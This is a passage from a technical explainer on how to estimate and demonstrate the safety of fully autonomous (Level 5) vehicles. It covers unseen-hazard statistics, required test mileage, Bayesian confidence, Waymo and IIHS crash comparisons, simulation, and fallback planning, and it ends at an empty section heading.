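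The method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain and their properties. Engineers split continuous quantities into ranges so that every situation falls into exactly one class. They give each property its own distribution, such as the share of railway lines that are urban. They then use simple functions to describe dependencies between properties, such as the tendency of high-speed lines to have long, straight sections. An algorithm turns these into a Bayesian network, a model that gives a probability for every combination of properties. The team can then draw random test cases from the network or reweight the results of tests it has already run.

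Because the test cases are random draws, ordinary statistics determine how many the team needs. For an observed failure rate p and a margin of error d, Wiesbrock gives

n ≥ (z ÷ d)² × p,

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose the requirement allows one failure in 1,000 test cases, and the software fails on about 0.4 in 1,000. A margin of 0.5 in 1,000 keeps the upper limit below the requirement, and it takes about 6,100 tests. If every rate were a thousand times lower, it would take 6.1 million.

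Before the first test, engineers need an ontology that covers the whole domain with a finite number of classes, a distribution for every property, and a function for every dependency that matters. The software's failure rate should be about the same throughout each class, because the method treats the members of a class as interchangeable. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can realistically divide a domain that finely in a systematic way, but argues that any approximation is better than none. He cites earlier experiments in which rough statistical models did better than combinatorial test selection.

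His worked example is a railway, which is more orderly than a road. Even there he leaves out dependencies between the actors, such as drivers slowing down as they approach a crossing, and he has yet to compare the method with conventional ones on a concrete AI system. A harder problem for Level 5 is that the model gives a probability of zero to any type missing from the ontology. If nobody listed horses, no test case will include one, and a perfect score won't be evidence of how the vehicle handles them. The method weights what engineers have listed, but it can't estimate how much they have left out.

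### The chance that the next event is new

We can estimate what the recordings are missing from the recordings we have. The Good–Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, does this using the number of types that have appeared exactly once. A log with many of these has probably missed many others by chance.

Suppose a type of event has probability p and a fleet has logged n independent events. The chance that the type is absent from the log is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it is absent and then occurs as the next event is

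p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The sum of this over all types is the chance that the next event is of a new type. Now add that next event to the log, which then holds n + 1 events. The chance that the type appears in the longer log exactly once is

(n + 1) × p(1 − p)ⁿ,

because its one appearance could be in any of n + 1 positions. The sum of this over all types is the expected number of types seen exactly once. The two sums differ only by the factor n + 1, so

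chance that the next event is new = expected number of types seen once in n + 1 events ÷ (n + 1).

*Forking* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the same identity for the possible continuations of a text. One extra event makes little difference in a long log, so a team can divide the number of types seen once by the number of events.

If a fleet has logged 10,000 events, and 200 types appear in the log exactly once, the estimated probability that the next event will be of a type not yet in the log is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%. The calculation doesn't require a list of the missing types or even their number. The 2% could consist of 2,000 types with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, or of 2 million types with a probability of 1 in 100 million each.

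One recording is seldom enough to train on, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from unseen types to types with too few examples. By the same algebra, the total probability of types seen fewer than three times is about

(f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃) ÷ n,

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of types seen once, twice and three times. If the log also contains 90 types seen twice and 60 seen three times, the result is (200 + 180 + 180) ÷ 10,000, or 5.6%.

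The estimate depends heavily on how finely the team sorts events into types. If the team treats every event as its own type because no two have identical speeds, all 10,000 types have been seen only once and the estimate is 100%. If the team puts every event into a single type, "driving", the estimate is zero.

A sorting scheme can also miss new combinations of familiar things. Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the sign up, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A log that records people, poles and stop signs separately would contain nothing new in either case. One sensible rule is to split a type whenever situations within it call for different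 responses.

### How test driving distorts the estimate

The derivation assumes that events are independent, that their probabilities stay fixed, and that the log comes from the same mix of conditions as future driving. Test programmes usually break these assumptions, because companies choose where to drive and send many cars over the same streets.

Recording the same event more than once makes the estimate too low. If three test cars pass the same street parade, the log contains three parades, and parades no longer count as a type seen once. If this happens to 120 of the 200 types seen once, the estimate falls from 2% to about 0.8%, although the log contains almost no new information. A team can reduce the error by counting everything its cars record at one place on one day as a single event.

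The choice of places has a larger effect. Suppose a company logs 9,500 events in Arizona, with 95 types seen once, and 500 events in Minnesota, with 50 types seen once, and none of these types appears in both states. The pooled estimate is 145 ÷ 10,000, or 1.45%, which is right for a fleet that keeps doing 95% of its driving in Arizona. The estimate for a fleet that divides its driving equally between the two states is the average of 1% and 10%, or 5.5%. The log provides no estimate for Montana. A Level 5 developer would therefore have to calculate a figure for each state and type of road, then weight the figures by expected use.

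An event also has to be logged before anyone can count it. If the software fails to detect a cable across the road and the safety driver steers around it without comment, the log will show an ordinary lane change.

### When to stop collecting

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses the coupon collector's problem to look for a point at which a team can stop collecting data. The problem is to work out how many random pictures of football players someone must collect to complete the set. Each scenario type corresponds to a player, and some players are rarer than others.

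The team takes the frequencies of the known types from its data and adds a hypothetical undiscovered type with probability p_new. It then simulates collecting scenarios many times to find S, the number it must record to have a 95% chance of seeing every type. If the team has recorded more than S scenarios without finding a new type, it can treat the list as complete for the chosen p_new and 95% probability.

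With 15 invented highway types, S was 2,991 for a p_new of 1 in 1,000 and 29,966 for a p_new of 1 in 10,000. When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the others, S is close to 3 ÷ p_new, because the chance of missing that type, (1 − p_new)^S, falls to 5% at about that point. In an invented city with 30 types, S was 46,007 even with a p_new of 1 in 1,000, because the rarest known types had probabilities of only 1 in 10,000 and so took a long time to collect.

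The result depends on p_new. Hauer and colleagues suggest estimating it iteratively, but they set it by hand in their experiments. They also assume independent samples and data diverse enough to cover the whole driving task, and they warn against recording everything on one 10-kilometre stretch of highway. One of their four examples uses real American data with only six types, which researchers had defined by hand. Hauer and colleagues note that this makes it impossible to discover a seventh type.

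This stopping rule suits a highway feature, where new types may eventually stop appearing, but it might never be met in an open domain. A fleet with a Good–Turing estimate of 2% would encounter about 50 new types in its next 3,000 events, so its list would still be incomplete.

### A hundred hazards or a million

New types may keep appearing for a very long time if each is extremely rare. Koopman has argued since 2018 that driving hazards are like this. A short list might contain 100 hazards, each of which a car meets once in a million miles on average, and a long list might contain a million hazards, each of which it meets once in ten billion miles. With either list, a car meets some hazard every 10,000 miles on average. The table shows what happens if a company drives test miles and fixes every hazard it finds.

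| | Short list: 100 hazards | Long list: 1,000,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between hazards before testing | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Different hazards found in 10 million test miles | All 100, almost certainly | About 1,000 |
| Hazards met exactly once, as a share of all encounters | Almost 0% | 99.9% |
| Miles between unfixed hazards afterwards | No hazards left | 10,010 |
| The same after 1 billion test miles | No hazards left | About 11,050 |

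The company can work through the short list in a few years of testing. With the long list, a billion test miles make the car only about 10% better. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, made a similar comparison between 100 surprises that each occur once in 100 million miles and 100,000 that each occur once in 100 billion. After a billion test miles, the company with the longer list has seen 1% of it, and its fixes have increased the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. His abstract *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a vehicle acceptably safe.

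The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show which list the real world resembles. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide, but by 2026 he wrote that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes. A company could check which list its own fleet's hazards resemble with the ratio in the third row of the table, and an assessor should ask for that figure. If nearly every hazard in the fleet's log is the only one of its kind, the company faces something like the long list.

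The table assumes that every fix works, which is optimistic. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

Treating every hazard as separate is pessimistic. Suppose the million hazards form 1,000 families of 1,000 members each, and fixing a few members fixes the whole family. A car would then meet each family once every 10 million miles, or about ten times in 100 million test miles.

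Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a tool that relies on such families. When the driving software fails, such as by overlooking a small, low obstacle that blends into the road, the tool proposes a cause and searches millions of hours of recordings for similar failures. A simulator then creates more examples in different weather and light. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, does not try to train against "black swan" events, its term for combinations of rare conditions that are essentially unrepeatable, so some of the tail would remain. The company gives no figures for how much the tool reduces failures. The approach also works only if a model trained on ten members of a family can handle the other 990.

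### New streets and new cities

Researchers can test a model in places that were absent from its training data, though they can't test it on hazards that nobody has thought of. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that NAVSIM, a standard benchmark, failed to test models in new places. It is built from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the recordings again so that only 0.2% did, and trained each model separately on the original and new divisions. They then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Only the original version might have trained on other drives through the same places.

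| Model | Score, original division | Score, places absent from training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

Scores run from 0 to 100. The change in the averages was modest, but the share of scenes on which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. The original version's lead was 6.9 points where one of its training drives had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and only 0.7 points elsewhere, so it was better mainly at places it had memorised. It even predicted roads that no camera could see. The lower score is the relevant one for a Level 5 claim, because any set of recordings will miss most of a country's roads.

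The new division still had all four cities in its training set. When Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of training, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP, which can't recognise a place, also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory of locations probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Another 2026 study, by Löwens and others, also left out Pittsburgh but found no drop for DrivoR. Poh and colleagues point out that its benchmark consists partly of computer reconstructions of scenes from positions off the recorded path, where memory of the original drive may help less. The Pittsburgh tests also used different models, so the results don't directly conflict. Poh and colleagues leave open whether the effect persists in reconstructed scenes.

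These tests score planned paths against recordings, so a model's mistakes never affect the situations it faces next. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) instead had models drive in simulation, training them in one town and testing them in four others. There, three methods completed an average of 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% of their tasks. The paper's proposed method had the lowest completion rate, but its collisions happened at an average of 4.9 km/h, against about 11 km/h for the other two. A company would train its system on far more than one simulated town, so the completion rates are a poor guide to commercial systems.

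Recordings from more places can help more than additional recordings from the same place. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that a model trained on 63,000 scenarios from varied places did better on a dataset from other cities than one trained on 200,000 scenarios from a single area. The models identified complex scenarios and did not drive, but the result is still a good reason not to accept total miles as a measure of coverage.

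Other researchers try to prepare a model for a particular new city. *CityGen* (2026) generates synthetic images in the city's style, and *RoCA* (2025) reports better planning than a baseline even before adaptation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) does this without recordings of human drivers there, and describes the industry's current expansion as gradual and city-by-city. A Level 5 developer could use such methods, but it would have to finish the work for the whole region before claiming Level 5, or build a car that adapts on arrival.

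Developers' demonstrations are weaker evidence than these tests. The British company Wayve has taken its cars on supervised tours of many cities. A robotics lecturer explains in The Conversation that Wayve uses a single learned system that doesn't rely heavily on detailed maps. A tour can show that such a car can drive in a city new to it. But the developer usually chooses the routes, and a safety driver can prevent the failures that an assessor would most want to count. A car with a problem that occurs once in 1,000 hours would also have about a 90% chance of completing 100 one-hour drives in 100 cities without showing it. These demonstrations would be more useful if an outside body chose the routes, checked that they were absent from the training data and published every intervention.

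### Can a learned model drive in an open world?

Gabriel Seiberth, a manager at EDAG, argues that Level 5 is technically impossible because the world varies endlessly. According to Auto.cz, he says that AI models do not really learn. Developers train them and then freeze them, and the frozen models fail in situations not covered in training. He considers it unrealistic to extend the training data to cover everything, because the possible variations are infinite. In a fleet of ten million vehicles, even an extremely rare case would happen every day. People cope by generalising and drawing analogies, an ability he believes current AI cannot acquire.

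Fleet size matters. If ten million automated cars each drive 30 miles a day, the fleet covers 300 million miles, and the long list of hazards would produce 30,000 encounters daily. Ten million human drivers driving the same distance would meet just as many, so the number of encounters counts against the automated cars only if they handle them worse than people do.

Seiberth's claim about frozen models, as Auto.cz reports it, is too strong. The models that Poh and colleagues tested were also frozen, and the three with sensors still scored between 77 and 90 in places absent from their training. These results show that failure outside the training data is a matter of degree, and Seiberth would need a further argument to show that it can't be reduced enough. They don't refute him entirely, since a new street in Boston is much less strange than a horse on a motorway. He also says a Level 5 car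 must manage without prior mapping, which SAE International's definition doesn't clearly require.

Developers of end-to-end systems, in which one learned model plans the driving from sensor data, expect generalisation to keep improving. In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, Kannan (2026), Motional's vice president of autonomy technology, argues that end-to-end training and models that combine vision, language and action could give cars more "common-sense intuition". This approach is appealing because engineers who write rules have to foresee each situation, whereas a model that has learned how animals generally move might give a loose horse enough room without any rule about horses.

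Developers disagree about whether a model will eventually learn to drive if it has enough data and computing power. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) rejects this approach as too slow when the target is a very low error rate in rare, dangerous situations. Their companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, observes that real learning systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements. Both men work for Mobileye, which has an alternative to sell, but they also have an interest in automated driving succeeding, so their doubts about scaling carry some weight.

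Koopman is nearly as pessimistic as Seiberth, but he doesn't claim that Level 5 is impossible. He thinks developers need to catch only enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, and that this is easily a decade away, if they can do it at all. He also argues that companies have already conceded the point by relying on remote assistants when the software's confidence is low. Remote help is a sensible precaution while the technology matures, but a car that depends on it is not yet evidence that software can drive everywhere.

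Neither Seiberth nor the developers say how often a model mishandles a type of event it has never encountered. Suppose 2% of events are of a new type and the model mishandles 10% of those. Then one in every 500 events is a new type that the model mishandles. Collecting more data lowers the 2%, and better generalisation lowers the 10%. If hazards resemble the long list, more data will barely lower the 2%, so a Level 5 developer has to lower the 10%.

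A team can estimate the second figure by withholding types of event from training, as in the tests of monitors. If the error rate on withheld types kept falling from one version of the model to the next, Seiberth's fixed limit would look doubtful. If it levelled off well above human drivers' rate in the same situations, his case would be much stronger.

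## Working out how much driving shows an acceptable crash rate

If a fleet drives far enough without killing anyone, its record is evidence of safety, even if engineers could not list every hazard in advance. But human drivers also go a very long way between deaths, so the fleet has to go even further. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their figures are for vehicles that can drive in all the conditions a human can, which SAE International calls Level 5.

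### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock start from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a vehicle has a probability F of causing a death in any one mile, it completes n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, a team needs a distance so long that a vehicle with rate F would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

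(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F.

At the human rate, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This result means that a vehicle with the human death rate would pass the test only one time in 20, not that the vehicle has a 95% probability of being as safe as people. A vehicle safer than human drivers could also easily fail. Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so a vehicle with half their death rate would average 1.5 and have only a 22% chance of finishing with none. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a death rate about 28 times lower than the human one. Allowing one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

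Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for measuring a rate and for showing an improvement.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

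They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate an acceptable death rate before vehicles went on sale. Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row. But even for Waymo, that total doesn't settle whether the death rate is acceptable, because the calculation depends on assumptions about the kind of driving those miles include.

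### Constant risk and representative miles

The formula assumes that the probability of a death is the same in every mile and that miles are independent. Software updates violate the first assumption. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers. Strictly, a company that updates its software has to start counting miles again, unless it can show that the update made nothing worse.

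Independence also fails when easy miles come in long runs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how much confidence a failure-free record supports when the assessor has some doubt about independence. As the record grows, confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because even unreliable software could get through a long run of benign conditions without failing.

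The calculation also assumes that test miles resemble future miles, and an unlimited domain causes more trouble for this assumption than for the others. Suppose a condition makes up a share v of test miles and a share w of future miles, and the vehicle's death rate in that condition is λ. The test puts an upper limit on the sum of v × λ over all conditions, but the future death rate is the sum of w × λ. In the worst case, the future death rate is the tested limit multiplied by the largest ratio of w to v.

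In the earlier example of two identical fleets, the Arizona fleet drives 1% of its miles on snow and the Minnesota fleet drives 19%. If the Arizona fleet completes 275 million miles without a death, the evidence limits its average to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. But that average could mean no deaths on dry roads and 109 per 100 million miles on snow. At those rates, the Minnesota fleet would have about 21 deaths per 100 million miles, 19 times the limit. If the test included no snow at all, it would set no limit on the death rate on snow.

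A Level 4 operator can keep w close to v by driving on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather as in the test. Customers decide where and when a Level 5 car drives, so the manufacturer can't keep future driving similar to the test.

### Twenty regions and one patch of fog

A manufacturer could test each region separately. Showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in each of 20 regions would take 20 × 275 million miles, or 5.5 billion. Jang gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet drove roughly 100 million in the following six months. At that pace, 5.5 billion miles would take about 27 years, and the software would change many times during that time.

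This distance is still too short for 95% confidence in all 20 results together, because each region's test has its own 5% chance of passing a vehicle that only matches the limit. Reaching that confidence would take about 550 million miles in each region, or 11 billion in total.

A test can miss the danger of a rare condition even if its miles are representative. Suppose 0.1% of driving is in dense fog, where the car's death rate is 50 times the average. Fog then adds about 5% to expected deaths (0.001 × 50). A test of 275 million miles includes only 275,000 miles of fog, with about 0.15 expected deaths, so the chance that nobody dies in fog is 86%. Ruling out such a high death rate with 95% confidence would take 5.5 million miles in fog, and a representative fleet would have to drive 5.5 billion miles to collect them.

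An extra 5% hardly changes the national average, but in a valley where 10% of driving is in fog, the death rate would be nearly six times that average. Twenty conditions that each added 5% would double the national total, so Koopman's argument about a heavy tail of rare hazards applies to crash rates too.

However, treating every region as a separate problem wastes information, because the same software drives in all of them. A car that yields to pedestrians in Ohio will probably do so in Indiana. The company may also have good evidence gathered before the first test mile.

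### Prior evidence

Bayesian statistics combines earlier evidence with a driving record. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible death rate before the test. Nobody can justify the details of such a distribution, and they heavily affect the result when the record contains few or no deaths.

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the vehicle meets a certain goal. The method then uses whichever distribution compatible with that belief gives the lowest confidence after the test.

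Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Their engineering goal, ε, was a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate p, and the assessor's prior confidence in that goal was θ. For a record without deaths, the worst distribution puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the human rate. A vehicle there is unsafe, but it is as hard as possible to tell apart from a safe one. Bayes' theorem then gives approximately

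confidence after n miles = θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε).

With 90% prior confidence, the vehicle needs 69 million death-free miles instead of the 275 million given by Kalra and Paddock's formula. With about 50%, it needs nearly the same distance as the formula gives, and with 10%, it needs 476 million miles. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test miles.

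The method therefore requires much of the confidence in the vehicle to come from the prior rather than from road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come partly from a separate safety system, such as one that stops the vehicle, if it is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. This is reasonable for a failed sensor but less convincing for a misread scene, because the safety system also has to detect that something is wrong. Before testing a Level 5 vehicle, the assessor would need 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement averaged over all the roads and weather in the vehicle's region, which is a strong prior belief.

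A strong prior also stops helping once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, conservative inference with 90% prior confidence requires 78.9 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, while Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion.

The calculation also needs detailed failure records. Salako and Muhammad studied a runtime monitor that can fail by missing a hazard or by raising a false alarm. Whether the log distinguishes the two makes no difference before any failure, but it can matter greatly after one. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct classifications and then fails once. Regaining 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct classifications if the calculation uses the type of failure, roughly a thousand times as many as if it ignores the type. Under a weaker prior, no number is enough. A company that doesn't log the type of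 failure could therefore be too optimistic even with a method designed to be conservative.

### Moving to another city

Zhao and colleagues also considered a vehicle that moves from city A to city B after driving 69 million death-free miles in A, enough for 95% confidence there. In their calculation, the number of miles it needs in B depends on the assessor's prior confidence that B is no more dangerous for the vehicle than A.

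| Prior confidence that B is no worse than A | New death-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that A needed because the assessor began in A with 90% confidence that the vehicle met a very demanding goal, but has only an indirect belief in B about how the two cities compare. An extremely long perfect record in A can even increase the distance needed in B, because the record is also consistent with A being unusually easy.

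If a manufacturer repeated this move for 19 more regions, treating each one separately, it would need about 430 million miles in total with 99% confidence in each move, or about 3.3 billion with 80%. Both are less than 5.5 billion, so prior evidence helps. 99% confidence is plausible for a move between two similar suburbs, but much less plausible for a move from Phoenix to a Minnesota winter.

Bishop and colleagues use related calculations to plan a gradual rollout, which Salako and Muhammad describe as "confidence bootstrapping". A small fleet drives safely for a while, its record supports a cautious prediction about a limited amount of future driving, and the company expands as the predictions improve. This limits the harm from a mistaken prior, but a vehicle intended to drive everywhere would spend years under restrictions.

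Insurers face a similar problem when they set a price for a new city. Jang gives each city a credibility weight, the share of its estimated crash rate that comes from its own record, with the rest coming from the wider model. In its simplest form, the weight for a city with E million miles and r crashes per million miles is

weight = E × r × τ² ÷ (E × r × τ² + 1),

where τ measures how much risk varies between cities. More crashes give a city's own record more weight, and so does greater variation between cities. Using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, Jang found weights between 0.12 and 0.46. Combining evidence from several cities also predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone. But more than 90% of the miles came from just three of the four areas, so the model had little evidence about how risk varies between cities.

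### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where it operates. It excludes freeways from the human figures, adjusts them to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and allows for injury crashes that people don't report. Over 271.3 million miles in five areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

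The published differences imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human benchmark rate, and three serious ones, compared with 58 expected. If the human rates were exact, the 95% intervals for the reduction would be about 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. The true uncertainty is greater because the human rates are also estimates.

Earlier comparisons gave similar results. Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and 79% fewer over 56.7 million, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Jang also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It found two bodily-injury claims, 92% fewer than for human-driven vehicles in the same areas.

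The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, checked the record independently, though it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted borderline cases against the automated cars. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The researchers compared these with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

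Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the reduction was 81% (interval 68% to 89%).

| Area | IIHS: driverless miles | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: driverless miles | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 76% fewer | 92.1 million | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 35% fewer | 82.4 million | 90% fewer |
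| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 71% fewer | 67.1 million | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 3% more | 21.1 million | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | Not included | Not included | 8.6 million | 87% fewer |

The Austin figure in the IIHS study is based on only two crashes. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many, which is too wide to show whether the crash rate was lower or higher than that of human drivers.

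The San Francisco figures differ because they use different benchmarks for human drivers. The IIHS comparison, which includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, gives human drivers 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark, adjusted for location and unreported crashes, is 6.71. Waymo's injury-crash rate is lower than both, but the percentage difference depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with.

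Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt, which makes Waymo look better in injury comparisons. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Streetsblog points out that crash counts leave out other failures, such as blocking emergency responders.

The IIHS data included no deaths involving Waymo's driverless cars, but this is weak evidence of a lower death rate. At the human rate in the same data, a fleet would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have a one-in-three chance of being involved in none. The evidence on injuries is much stronger and makes a lower death rate likely too, though the proportion of crashes that kill someone may differ between automated and human driving.

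### From five cities to everywhere

These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people in the places and conditions where they have driven. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to new locations or to other companies. Most other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for them.

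Waymo's record gives some reason to expect success in similar cities. Its cars' injury-crash rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, while the human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. The cars' performance therefore seems to vary less from city to city than the danger to human drivers.

Five cities are a small sample, however many miles were driven in them. The zero-failure formula also works for cities. If a company would succeed in a share s of cities, its chance of succeeding in five out of five is s⁵, which equals 5% when s is 55%. Five successes therefore support only the claim that the company would succeed in more than about 55% of cities. Supporting 90% would take 29 successes in a row. These figures assume that the cities are a random sample, but Waymo chose where to operate and prepared for each launch. Its record is therefore better evidence that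 this process works than that its cars could drive in a city without preparation.

The gap is larger for a trip on the snowy gravel road near Duluth. Testing in five cities with little snow includes almost no miles like that trip, so the ratio of future to test exposure is very large. Another 200 million miles in the same cities would make the estimates for those cities more precise but would add little evidence about the Duluth trip.

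### Simulation and accelerated testing

Simulated miles are cheap and endanger nobody, but simulating ordinary traffic doesn't make deaths more common. Measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% still takes 8.8 billion miles. In 2024, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named the underlying problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain very little information about them, which makes driving models harder to train and test.

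Accelerated testing makes rare events more common and then corrects for the change. In the fog example, a simulator could spend half its miles in fog instead of 0.1%. Each simulated death in fog would then count as 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or one five-hundredth of a death, in the estimate for ordinary driving. The team could collect 5.5 million foggy miles in a run of 11 million miles instead of 5.5 billion.

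This saving depends on knowing how common fog is. If the true share is 0.3%, the estimate will include only a third of the deaths that fog causes. The simulator must also reproduce how fog affects the sensors and other drivers. Reweighting can't account for hazards that nobody thought to include, such as loose horses. Accelerated testing is therefore a good way to handle known rare conditions, but it doesn't solve the problem of an unlimited domain. Salako and Muhammad add that such methods typically need fully specified priors, detailed data or a validated simulation model.

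More recent simulators try to generate dangerous situations that engineers have not scripted. *TeraSim* (2025) describes one that surrounds the test vehicle with simulated traffic behaving like real road users. In about 6,000 runs, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. A simulator can therefore produce a crash rate as well as a list of failures. But the planner received perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights, so the test excluded perception errors. A rate of one crash every 240 miles is also much easier to measure than a death rate close to that of human drivers. Validating the figure would require comparing it with the same software's record on real roads.

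Simulation may be more useful as prior evidence than as a replacement for road miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that failure-free simulated driving could raise the assessor's initial confidence, but only as far as the simulator can be trusted. If there is a 10% chance that the simulator misses a serious danger, perfect simulated results alone can't justify more than about 90% confidence that the vehicle meets its goal. In their example, the vehicle would still need to drive 69 million miles on real roads without a death. For Level 5, those miles would have to match the mix of roads and weather across the whole region.

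## Planning what the vehicle does when it cannot cope

Even a fleet with an excellent crash record will meet conditions its software can't handle, so engineers have to decide in advance what the car does then. At Levels 3 and 4, they start from the operational design domain (ODD). The system won't engage outside the ODD, and near the edge it hands over to a person or performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition. Keeping the car inside its ODD is important to the safety case, and *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* offers four generic strategies for doing so.

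A Level 5 car's operating domain has no boundary, so approaching one can't trigger either safeguard. Engineers have to base the trigger instead on an estimate of whether the car, in its present state, can drive the next stretch safely.

| Step | Levels 3 and 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | Refuse to engage outside the ODD | Estimate whether the car can finish the trip |
| On the road | Compare conditions with the ODD's limits | Compare what the road ahead demands with what the car can do now |
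| Trigger | The edge of the ODD is near | Ability may fall short before the next safe stopping place |
| Response | Hand over (Level 3) or stop (Level 4) | Slow down, reroute, wait, stop or ask for advice |
| Restart | Conditions are back inside the ODD | Ability exceeds demand by a margin, so the car doesn't keep stopping and starting |

The two triggers can fail in different ways. Engineers set a rain limit before the car goes on sale, and a rain gauge can check whether the rain exceeds it. The car's present ability has to be estimated, partly by monitors that miss hazards and raise false alarms. If the estimate is too high, the car keeps driving in conditions it cannot handle, and if it is too low, the car blocks a road unnecessarily.

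### Choosing a response

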